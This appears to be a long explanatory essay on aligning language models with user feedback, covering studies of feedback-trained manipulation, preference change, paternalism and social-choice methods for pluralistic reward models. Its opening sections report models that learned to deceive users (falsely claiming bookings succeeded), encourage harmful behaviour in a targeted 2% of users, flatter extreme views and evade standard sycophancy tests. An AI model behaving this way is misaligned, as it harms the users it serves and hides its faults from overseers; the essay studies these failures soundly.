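Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training does. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest responses. Other language models played the users, in about 128,000 different starting situations of four kinds:

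- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked for advice. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more of them went ahead.
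- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the model learned to agree with even the most extreme ones.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The researchers then made the therapy users more realistic by having only some of them reward harmful answers. Even when just 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the descriptions implied that these users were gullible, but the result held without that clue.

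None of the remedies worked reliably. Mixing in standard safety data made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful before each round often helped, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

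Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original model. Safety data improved the scores but did not fix the behaviour in the therapy chats, so a developer could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The researchers designed the users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist, not how common they are. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the design is unrealistic. For example, simulated users who took up the harmful behaviour always enjoyed it. Most of the model's bad behaviour also exploited wishes or blind spots that the users already had. The advice conversations come closest to Bob's case, because the model changed what undecided users did, but nobody measured a lasting change in what they valued.

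### Evidence since 2024

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a response a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. They then trained a chatbot on this reward together with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a version that gave hearts a small weight received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and a version with three times that weight received 28% more. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and training it too hard for hearts could make it end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

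Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. Continued use is weak evidence of benefit, as is OpenAI's count of returning users. The cheerful goodbyes confirm that a model can learn to game real users' feedback, though they are far less serious than encouraging drug use.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to be truthful.

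The main evidence on the other side is *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), in which Yang, Zehr and colleagues measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models. After learning to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This is good evidence that ordinary flattery mostly comes from sources other than preference training. It is weaker evidence that preference training doesn't cause targeted manipulation, because the training used fixed datasets instead of users' reactions to the latest model. Average scores on sycophancy tests are also the kind of measure that failed to detect the problem in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

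There is less evidence on whether AI changes what real people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. They chose immediately afterwards, so the effect may not have lasted. By contrast, in the month-long trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, the relationship-seeking chatbot began 11 percentage points ahead on how engaging people found it, but its appeal faded, so later judgments were less favorable.

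### Constructive Alignment

*Constructive Alignment* (2026), by Kanwal and Tran, starts from the view that AI systems will inevitably influence people's preferences, and asks how to limit that influence. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, a person's identity and her values. A system should try to improve her well-being over time, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints:

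- *Inner coherence* limits how much the system sets her layers of preference against each other, for example by feeding a short-term want that undermines a value.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how dissatisfied she is when she looks back.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast her preferences move from where they would otherwise have been.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids making her factual beliefs less accurate, on average.
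- *Empowerment* favours keeping her options open when the system is unsure what she wants.

The measure of later endorsement is:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T), which must not exceed ε_refl

Here τ is everything that happened, θ_T is her preferences at the end, and D_refl measures how dissatisfied her final self is with what happened. D_refl is high if she would prefer that some readily available change had been made. The traveller could easily have flown direct, so her trip would score badly. But if Bob has become a contented conspiracy theorist, he wouldn't change anything, so converting him scores perfectly. Used alone, this measure has the same flaw as judging by the final self.

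The other constraints are meant to catch such cases, and they work better together. If the conspiracy theories are false, epistemic integrity rules them out. But it covers only factual errors, so it wouldn't stop a system from gradually making someone care more about money and less about her friends. The remaining constraint, bounded influence, measures how far her expected preferences with the system are from those under some baseline, and caps both the change per step and the total.

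The distance formula compares averages, which can hide large changes. A system equally likely to make someone much more or much less religious would register no expected change. If a developer averaged across all users, moving 2% of them by 10 units and leaving the rest alone would register as a change of only 0.2 units. The calculation would have to cover each person separately and include the whole range of possible changes.

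Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they leave much undefined. They don't specify how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict, dissatisfaction and distance, where to set the limits, which baseline to use, or how to estimate errors in belief. For reflective endorsement, somebody also has to decide when to ask and which parts of the past count as changeable. These choices determine whether a system may nudge Diana, so Constructive Alignment is a useful list of what to specify, but developers can't yet run it as a method.

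### Adaptive preferences

Limiting an AI's influence on people's preferences assumes that those preferences were reasonably sound before the AI arrived. That may not be true of *adaptive preferences*, which people have adjusted to fit the options open to them. The philosopher Jon Elster compared some of these to the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

Suppose a woman at a company that has never promoted women says she doesn't want to be a manager. An assistant helps her stay in her current job, and a year later she says she is happy. Her preference has passed the test, but she has never experienced being a manager. Bounded influence would also protect her preference, because the baseline is a world in which the company never promotes her. Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where existing preferences reflect discrimination,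 addiction or violence.

This doesn't justify an assistant in concluding that she secretly wants to manage people. The philosopher Donald Bruckner has defended many adaptive preferences as rational and proposed using the person's own appraisal to tell which ones are rational. That brings back the regress, since her appraisal may have adapted too. A better test would be to change her options, for example by finding a company that would let her run a project for a month. If she then went back to her old job, her preference for it would be much better supported. The month might also change her, but she would at least be judging from experience of both kinds of work.

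### Paternalism

An assistant that treats what people say as a hypothesis may come to treat "no" as one too. In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that anyone who claims to know people's "real" selves can ignore what they actually want, and even coerce them on their own behalf. Williams and colleagues found something like this when they had their manipulative model write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often justified deceiving users for their own good. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers, but it shows how easily concern for someone's deeper interests can serve as an excuse.

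The usual reply is to separate what the person values from who gets to decide. An assistant can be unsure whether the traveller really wants the cheapest flight, so it can ask about the layovers and tell her about the night in the airport, but it must then book whichever ticket she picks. This works well for flights. As with the smoker, her choice once she knows the facts is also better evidence of what she values.

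However, questions and information can influence people's answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that wording a question to favour one of two theories of how people choose made the answers fit that theory better. Kanwal and Tran cite the well-known finding that people prefer a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate instead of its death rate. The booking model also left the decision to users when it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in bad weather. A rule that allows assistants to question and inform users must therefore also forbid training that rewards assistants for getting a particular answer.

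More information may not protect people either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), labelling content as AI-generated hasn't proved effective against manipulation, and people who know a lot about AI are just as likely as others to be deceived. Telling the traveller about a layover is still worthwhile, but warning her that the assistant might be manipulating her probably won't do much to protect her.

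Leaving the decision to the person also doesn't settle whether her past or present self should decide. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to override one of the two requests. It could remind her of the earlier one and then do as she asks now, unless she had agreed to something stricter, such as a day's delay. This treats her present self as the default authority, which seems right for food, but the developer has to choose that default because no amount of data about her preferences can determine which self to obey.

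Some people can't safely make a decision at the time, such as the users in the Claude conversation study who believed that intelligence agencies were watching them. In such cases, doctors assess a patient's capacity to consent separately from whether they like her choice. An assistant would need a similarly narrow exception, with conditions that someone other than the assistant had set in advance. If the assistant could infer incapacity from disagreement, it could overrule any user who disagreed with it.

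Even an assistant that left every decision to its users could learn to change what they want if its training rewarded their later approval. A developer could reduce this risk by asking people beforehand what would count as success. If the traveller says she wants to arrive in time for the dinner and then sleeps through it, the trip failed by both her earlier and her later standards, and the developer can use that for training fairly safely. If she gets everything she hoped for and then decides she wanted something else, the assistant can ask what she would like next time, but the developer should leave her change of mind out of the reward. The drawback is that the assistant would learn nothing from changes for the better, and Diana's trainer would nudge her only if she had asked for it before she got tired.

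## Fitting one model to many people who disagree

Developers usually train one reward model on feedback from many people. The Bradley-Terry formula behind RLHF gives each response a single score, so when two people choose differently, the model treats the difference as random error around a value they share. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one user prefers a formal answer, another prefers a casual one, and the reward model scores the two answers about equally, which suits neither user. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use the term "mythical user" for the person whose tastes such a model describes. According to Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, developers often remove the disagreement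 even earlier by replacing several annotators' votes with one label for the majority's choice.

An assistant that tests value hypotheses can make the same mistake. Suppose a travel company's assistant needs one default ticket for all its customers. Ticket X is cheap but fixed, and ticket Y costs slightly more but is flexible. The assistant considers two hypotheses, that everyone prefers X and that everyone prefers Y, and assumes that people report their preference correctly 60% of the time. If 60 out of 100 travellers choose X, the evidence favours the first hypothesis by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. More answers in the same proportion would make the assistant surer, but both hypotheses are false, because 60 of the travellers have firm plans and want X, while the other 40 have plans that often change and want Y. If the assistant books X for everyone, the results will confirm "this customer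 wants the cheap ticket" for the first group and refute it for the second.

Asking travellers again after their trips can remove some of the disagreement. A few will have chosen X because they wrongly expected their plans to hold, and they will switch to Y after losing a ticket. The disagreement that remains probably reflects different circumstances or values, and no single score can represent it.

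### A 60/40 split

Suppose X is worth 1 to the travellers with firm plans and Y is worth 0.9, because they would save a little money with X. To the other 40%, X is worth 0 and Y is worth 1. Each person reports only which ticket is better. With two options, the reward gap that best fits their answers is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favour of X, so RLHF would train the assistant to book X. The average values are:

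- X: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60
- Y: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94

The majority would lose only 0.1 each by switching to Y, while the minority would gain 1 each. The comparisons don't show this, because every vote counts the same.

The result can improve when people answer less reliably. If each traveller follows the standard choice model with β at 5, those who slightly prefer X choose it only 62% of the time, while those who need Y almost always choose Y. X then gets 38% of the votes and Y wins. With β at 20, the first group chooses X 88% of the time, and X wins with 53%. The winner changes when β is about 16. People's inconsistency carries information about how much they care, and careful annotators provide less of this information because they answer more consistently.

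If people gave numerical ratings after the trips, Y would average 0.94 and X would average 0.60. But averaging assumes that a point on one person's scale is worth as much as a point on another's. The ratings would look the same if each point on the majority's scale stood for seven times as much as a point on the minority's, but the majority's gain from X would then be 0.6 × 0.1 × 7 = 0.42, slightly more than the minority's loss of 0.40.

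### Comparing one person's scale with another's

Economists have long argued about whether anyone can make such comparisons. The British economist Lionel Robbins objected to a popular argument for redistributing income, which held that an extra pound means less to the rich than to the poor, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Robbins (1932) accepted that economists can rank one person's preferences by asking him or watching what he does. But if two people disagree about which of them gets more satisfaction from his income, asking them both doesn't settle it, and examining their bloodstreams would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". If a member of a privileged caste claimed to get ten times as much satisfaction as other people from the same income, they might find his claim hateful but couldn't prove it false.

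Robbins thought economists should go on making interpersonal comparisons of utility, although many people remember him as having banned them. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* corrects that impression by quoting a reply he published in 1938. He considered it "morally revolting" in most cases for political calculations not to treat people as equals. He only wanted economists to admit that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction was "more ethical than scientific". In the reply, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he said the dispute had very slender practical implications.

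John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist, thought such comparisons were factual claims that people often get wrong. His example in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) is someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. Harsanyi supposed that one set of psychological laws determines how much anyone enjoys anything:

U = V(A, R)

Here A is the person's situation, including her resources, and R is everything about her that affects her tastes, such as her genes, education and experiences. V is the same for everyone. Nobody knows V well, and people make especially large errors when judging people from other cultures, but an inaccurate estimate can still be meaningful. Harsanyi admitted that some cases might be hopeless. For example, if a group claims to love a very esoteric kind of abstract art, an outsider may never find out whether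 they enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

He also pointed out that averaging requires comparing only *differences* in utility. If one traveller adds 10 to all her ratings, the ranking of the tickets stays the same, but if she multiplies them by 10, it may change. A rule that favours whoever is worst off requires comparing *levels* of utility. The comparisons a developer has to defend therefore depend on which aggregation rule it chooses.

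Harsanyi had another argument for using the average, which *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes. Someone with an equal chance of ending up in anybody's place would value each option at the average of everyone's utilities. In the ticket example, she would have a 40% chance of being a traveller to whom X is worthless. This is a good reason to care about the average, but to calculate it she still has to know how bad each place would be.

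For the tickets, Harsanyi's view seems more useful. Most people understand that losing a whole fare is usually worse than paying a bit extra, and a company could check by asking travellers what they had to give up. It is much harder to say whether one user's dislike of a bubbly tone outweighs another's enjoyment of it. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposes using the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as a common unit. A developer could then count these units, but would still have to assume that each one matters equally for everyone, which Robbins would call an ethical assumption.

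A developer can make this assumption without noticing. In the PRISM dataset, about 1,500 participants rated responses from 1 to 100. *PEARL* (2026) converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and keeps only sets of four responses whose ratings are spread over more than 0.3, which leaves 18.5% of the interactions. If the conversion is the same for everyone, a person who rates everything between 60 and 85 drops out of the data. Stretching each person's ratings to fill the scale would keep her in, but then her mild dislike of a response would count as much as someone else's strong dislike.

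### Hidden context and Borda count

*Hidden context* is anything that affects people's judgments but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term for who is judging, the instructions they followed, the day of the week, and even their random mistakes. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most users but much worse for students who need it to afford college.

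Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, an ordinary reward model ranks responses by their *Borda count*. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random person prefers it to another response, averaged over all the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it.

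A Borda count depends on which other options are available. Suppose the travel company adds ticket Z, which is the same as Y but with a pointless booking fee. The majority ranks them X, Y, Z and the minority ranks them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. Y beats X 40% of the time and always beats Z, so it averages 70% and now ranks first. If the company had instead added a copy of X with a pointless fee, X would have averaged 80% and Y 40%. Nobody wants either new ticket, but adding one can decide which group gets its way. With a chatbot, the outcome can depend on which responses the developer included in the comparisons.

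The Borda count also limits how much a strong preference can matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile in people's own rankings. A student who can't attend college without the Pell Grant can therefore do no more than rank information about it first. The researchers note that this limit also has advantages, because a system that favoured whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

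Hidden context is harmless if it adds independent errors with the same ordinary distribution to the value of every response, because the reward model still ranks responses by their average value. But no method that learns only which option people chose can always recover that ranking, even from unlimited data. In the ticket example, if X were worth 0.99 to the minority instead of 0, they would still choose Y, and the votes would still split 60/40. But the average value of X would be 0.996, so X would be better than Y.

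### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a range of scores instead of one, a method they call distributional preference learning. One version describes the scores by an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve like the one in the Bradley-Terry formula. The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. The developer can tell from a wide range of scores that people judge the response very differently.

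The first test of the method used made-up options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. Half the people valued an option above 0.8 at twice its number, and the rest valued it at zero, so its average value was still its own number. An ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda count, which ranks option 0.95 equal to option 0.425. The distributional models correctly gave each option above 0.8 a wide range of scores.

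They then used a public dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs of responses for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The reward models' training data didn't include which instruction applied to each pair. The researchers tested whether each model scored a safe response higher than one from a successful *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. They also measured how often its scores matched annotators' judgments of helpfulness.

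| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the jailbroken response | Agreed on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

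The cautious versions judge each response by the 1st percentile of its range of scores. This avoids responses that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. The models' results also showed that something was missing from the data. In the mean-and-variance version, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined.

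This is good evidence that the method can find a conflict between two sets of instructions without labels, but weaker evidence about conflicts between people. Judging a response by its 1st percentile gives a very small minority a veto, which makes sense for jailbreaks but would let a few irritated users suppress information about the Pell Grant. The method also can't recover strength of preference that the comparisons don't contain. With only X and Y, the mean-and-variance formula depends on the sum of the two variances, so it fits the 60/40 split equally well whether X or Y is the divisive ticket.

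### How much value can be lost

Gölz and colleagues calculate how bad this can get. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that average utility could be as low as half of what was possible. In the ticket example, choosing X over Y reduces average utility by a factor of 0.94/0.60 = 1.57.

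They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person answers according to the standard choice model with the same β. They then prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

D = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β))/(1 − exp(−β))

If people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34. Even with unlimited data, the best possible guarantee is then about 43% of the achievable average.

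The cause is the S-shape of the choice curve. Doubling a small preference nearly doubles its effect on how a person votes, but doubling a large one has little effect because the person was already almost certain to vote that way. Suppose β is 4.6, and 2.3% of users value response A at 1 and all other responses at 0. The remaining users value A at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The two groups' votes then cancel out, and every comparison comes out 50/50. Response A is worth 0.023 on average and each of the others 0.0098, a ratio of 2.34, but the data don't show which response is A. If there are many responses, a method that has to guess will almost always miss it.

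For large β, the bounds are roughly:

| Method | Training can change the model freely | Training must keep the model close to its starting point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any method with one comparison per person | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF | Between β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit |

*Nash learning from human feedback* replaces the reward model with a game between two policies, each optimized to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. The result is a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture beats on average, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues turn this result about votes into one about utility by drawing straight lines above and below the choice curve, which gives the bound D.

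RLHF does worse because it has to fit one set of scores to all the comparisons. Suppose β is 10 and there are three responses. Almost everyone values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while 0.02% of people value only B, at 1. Nearly all the comparisons involve C. A and B usually lose to C, but B wins slightly more often because of the few people who value it, so the reward model scores B above A. If the starting model almost never produces C and training is only allowed to change it slightly, RLHF has to choose between A and B. It picks B, which has an average value of 0.0002, over A, which has an average value of about 0.1.

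This example requires the compared responses to differ greatly from those the starting model writes. Developers often compare the model's own responses, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. Their results also concern worst cases, so they don't show that current chatbots lose this much. The problem can also affect evaluation. The public leaderboard Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting the same formula to users' votes, and its top model could be much less useful to the average user than one it ranks lower.

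Gölz and colleagues also put everyone's utilities on the same scale, which requires a comparison between people that Robbins considered an ethical judgement. Their model does not include errors in people's forecasts. If travellers choose X because they wrongly expect not to change their plans, even a method with a distortion of 1 would give them what they mistakenly wanted.

### Learning several reward models

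A developer can train several reward models instead of one. Halpern and colleagues train a weighted collection of them so that, for each pair of options, the weighted share of models that score an option higher matches the share of people who prefer it. They call such a collection *pairwise calibrated*. For the tickets, a model that scores X higher would get a weight of 60% and a model that scores Y higher would get 40%. To measure the collection's error, they square the difference between the two shares for each pair and average over all pairs.

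They build the collection one model at a time, training each new model on the remaining errors and then adjusting all the weights. On four datasets, collections of two to four models had a lower error than any single model that always picks one response could achieve. The gains levelled off at around six models. This comparison somewhat favours the collection, because a single Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60/40 split if it reports a probability. The advantage of the collection is that each member represents a consistent point of view, so the developer can train a different assistant on each and let users choose between them, or show users several answers.

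The method requires a moderate amount of extra computation and human judgment. Training time grows in proportion to the number of models, and several people have to judge each pair (between 3.5 and 10 judgments on average in these datasets, although one dataset used simulated judges). The method works without data on who the judges were, but it can't identify the real groups. If two questions both split 60/40, the vote shares don't show whether the same people were in the minority both times. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove reward models that represent extreme views without adding much error. That could keep out dangerous views, but it could also remove the views of a 10% minority that disagreed with everyone else about everything.

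If the assistant knows which group a user belongs to, it can give different people different answers. Booking X for travellers with firm plans and Y for the rest gives an average value of 1, compared with 0.94 for booking Y for everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to do this when groups overlap, for example when a traveller is both a student and a parent. Their method guarantees the distortion D for every group at once, and the distortion can get close to 1 for a group whose members nearly all have the same favourite response.

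They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and other people's ratings to measure the result. On average, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, which means it got about 93% of the value of its own best fixed choice instead of 78%. The data required grows slowly with the number of groups but quickly as groups get smaller. For the same accuracy, a group that makes up 1% of users requires about 50 times as many people in the training data as one that makes up half. The developer also has to name the groups in advance, so if the admissions company doesn't ask about income, nothing in the method specifically protects low-income students.

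Other methods learn a reward for each user. One of them, LoRe, gives everyone the same small set of reward directions and gives each user a personal weight for each direction, as *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) explains:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V w_u

Here e(x, y) is a list of numbers describing request x and response y, the columns of V are the shared directions, and w_u contains user u's weights. If the directions happened to be price and flexibility, two weights would describe a traveller, and the assistant could estimate both from a few comparisons.

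It still has to get those comparisons from her. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) could compare its method with LoRe and similar methods on only one group of benchmarks, because users in the other groups had a history but no labelled preferences. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) looks for ways to learn personal rewards when the training data doesn't identify the annotators. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead uses a language model to help each user work out her preferences in a conversation.

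Gains on the usual personalization tests deserve some caution because many of the users are artificial. Two of the three benchmarks in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) construct preferences from qualities of the responses, and the third simulates users by combining existing reward models. Real users' preferences may be less regular. A personal reward model could also make manipulation easier. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the 2% of users who rewarded it, and a model of each user's approval would let a system identify those users.

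### People missing from the data

All these methods learn only from the people in the dataset, and outcomes affect who stays in it. Suppose the travel company makes X the default for 100 travellers, and each year half of the remaining travellers who need Y leave. If the company had everyone who was left try both tickets and averaged their ratings, it would find:

| | Travellers who prefer X | Travellers who need Y | Average for X | Average for Y |
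| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| After one year | 60 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| After two years | 60 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| After three years | 60 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

By the third year, X has the higher average, although it is no better for anyone than at the start. The company could see this as evidence that it was right all along.

If the company knows the original proportions, it can count each of the five remaining travellers eight times. But they probably stayed because losing a ticket bothered them less, which would make them unrepresentative of the 40. The company would do better to contact some of the people who left, as the year-long survey of Character.AI users did.

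Researchers also remove people who provide too little data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) excludes PRISM users with fewer than six conversations, leaving 1,287 of roughly 1,500. In a dataset of Reddit summaries, it excludes annotators with fewer than 50 judgments, leaving 40 people with about 3,750 pairs each. Such cutoffs are reasonable when testing whether a method can learn individual tastes, but a company that filtered its outcome data the same way would tend to exclude people who tried the system a few times and gave up.

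Other people are missing from the data because they never used the system. Suppose an assistant recommends holiday flats in a quiet building. A hundred guests each gain 0.3 points, and 40 neighbours each lose 1 point from the noise. Guests and neighbours together lose 10 points, but the guests' ratings show only an average gain of 0.3. Surveying more guests, or surveying them a month later, wouldn't reveal the loss. Fitting a separate reward model to each guest wouldn't reveal it either, since the neighbours have no accounts. The company would have to ask the neighbours directly.

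## Deciding between people whose interests conflict

Suppose the company that recommends holiday flats does ask the neighbours. The guests say they will enjoy their stay, the neighbours say they will lose sleep, and both turn out to be right. Nobody has changed their mind about what matters either, so the outcome gives no reason to revise anyone's stated preferences. The company still has to decide whether to keep recommending the flats.

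*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats this kind of conflict as a source of misalignment separate from wrong objectives and from people's lack of information about what an AI system is doing. A system with neither of those problems can still serve one group in ways that harm another. The paper concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of governance, because somebody has to decide whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what losses are acceptable. That seems right in the case of the flats, though it leaves open how to decide.

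### Counting everyone affected

Dewey's answer began with whose interests count. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he noted that an arrangement between two parties often affects others who had no say in it. He defined a public as everyone affected by such indirect effects seriously enough that the effects need to be managed systematically. The neighbours are a public in this sense, because the noise affects them and they had no part in the deal between the guests and the company. Dewey also thought that experts couldn't work out such effects without asking the people affected, because the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. A developer who followed him would collect outcomes from everyone a system affects, including people who don't use it.

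Critics usually object that Dewey doesn't say how to weigh the consequences after counting them. A complete list of who gained and who lost is compatible with almost any decision. Dewey distrusted fixed formulas and would probably have told the company to try a policy, see what it did to everyone, and adjust it. This is good advice while the company is still learning. It might discover that enforcing quiet hours solves most of the problem. But eventually the company will know roughly what each policy does to each group, and the groups will still disagree.

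### The average and the worst-off

Suppose the company has three policies to choose from and can put everyone's gains and losses on one scale (which already requires comparing one person's points with another's):

| Policy | Each of 100 guests | Each of 40 neighbours | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommend every flat | +0.6 | −1 | +0.14 |
| Recommend only flats with enforced quiet hours | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.11 |
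| Recommend no flats in the building | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Companies with the same accurate figures will choose different policies if they follow different rules. A company that maximizes the average will recommend every flat. One that protects whichever group does worst will recommend none, because the neighbours lose 0.1 even with quiet hours. This seems excessive, since the guests give up 20 points in total to spare the neighbours 4. A company that counts losses double will choose quiet hours, which score 20 − 8 = 12, while recommending every flat scores 60 − 80 = −20.

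The table shows only gains and losses, not how well off anyone is overall. If the guests are families who can't afford a hotel and the neighbours are rich, a rule that helps whoever is worst off would recommend every flat.

Some rules fall between maximising the average and protecting the worst-off. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but *Nash welfare*, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, ranks the first higher. For four people, the products are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 and 3 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 9. Multiplication gives strange results with negative numbers, so the company would have to choose a new zero point before using this rule on the flats, and that choice could affect the result.

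The usual training data can't support such rules. Votes between two responses split 50/50 if everyone is indifferent, but also if half the people love the first and hate the second while the other half feel the reverse. A rule that gives weight to equality has to distinguish these cases, and one comparison per person isn't enough to do so. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person are enough, under some assumptions about how people's preferences are structured. If the developer repeated the same question, for example, indifferent people would change their answer about half the time, while people with strong feelings would almost always repeat it. How long people take to answer can also indicate how much they care.

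### Arrow's theorem

A company that doesn't trust its scale can ask people only to rank the policies. In 1951, the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this has a price. He looked for a rule that would turn everyone's rankings into one ranking for the group. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, summarise his conditions:

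- The rule must work whatever rankings people submit.
- The group's ranking must cover all the options and be consistent, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so must the group.
- Whether the group ranks A above B must depend only on how people rank those two. This is known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only rules that satisfy all of these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always become the group's.

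Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10), and C to A (15 to 8). These majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's own preferences are consistent.

Any of the three options can win, depending on which well-known rule is used to break the circle. A Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority, A's win over B, which leaves B on top.

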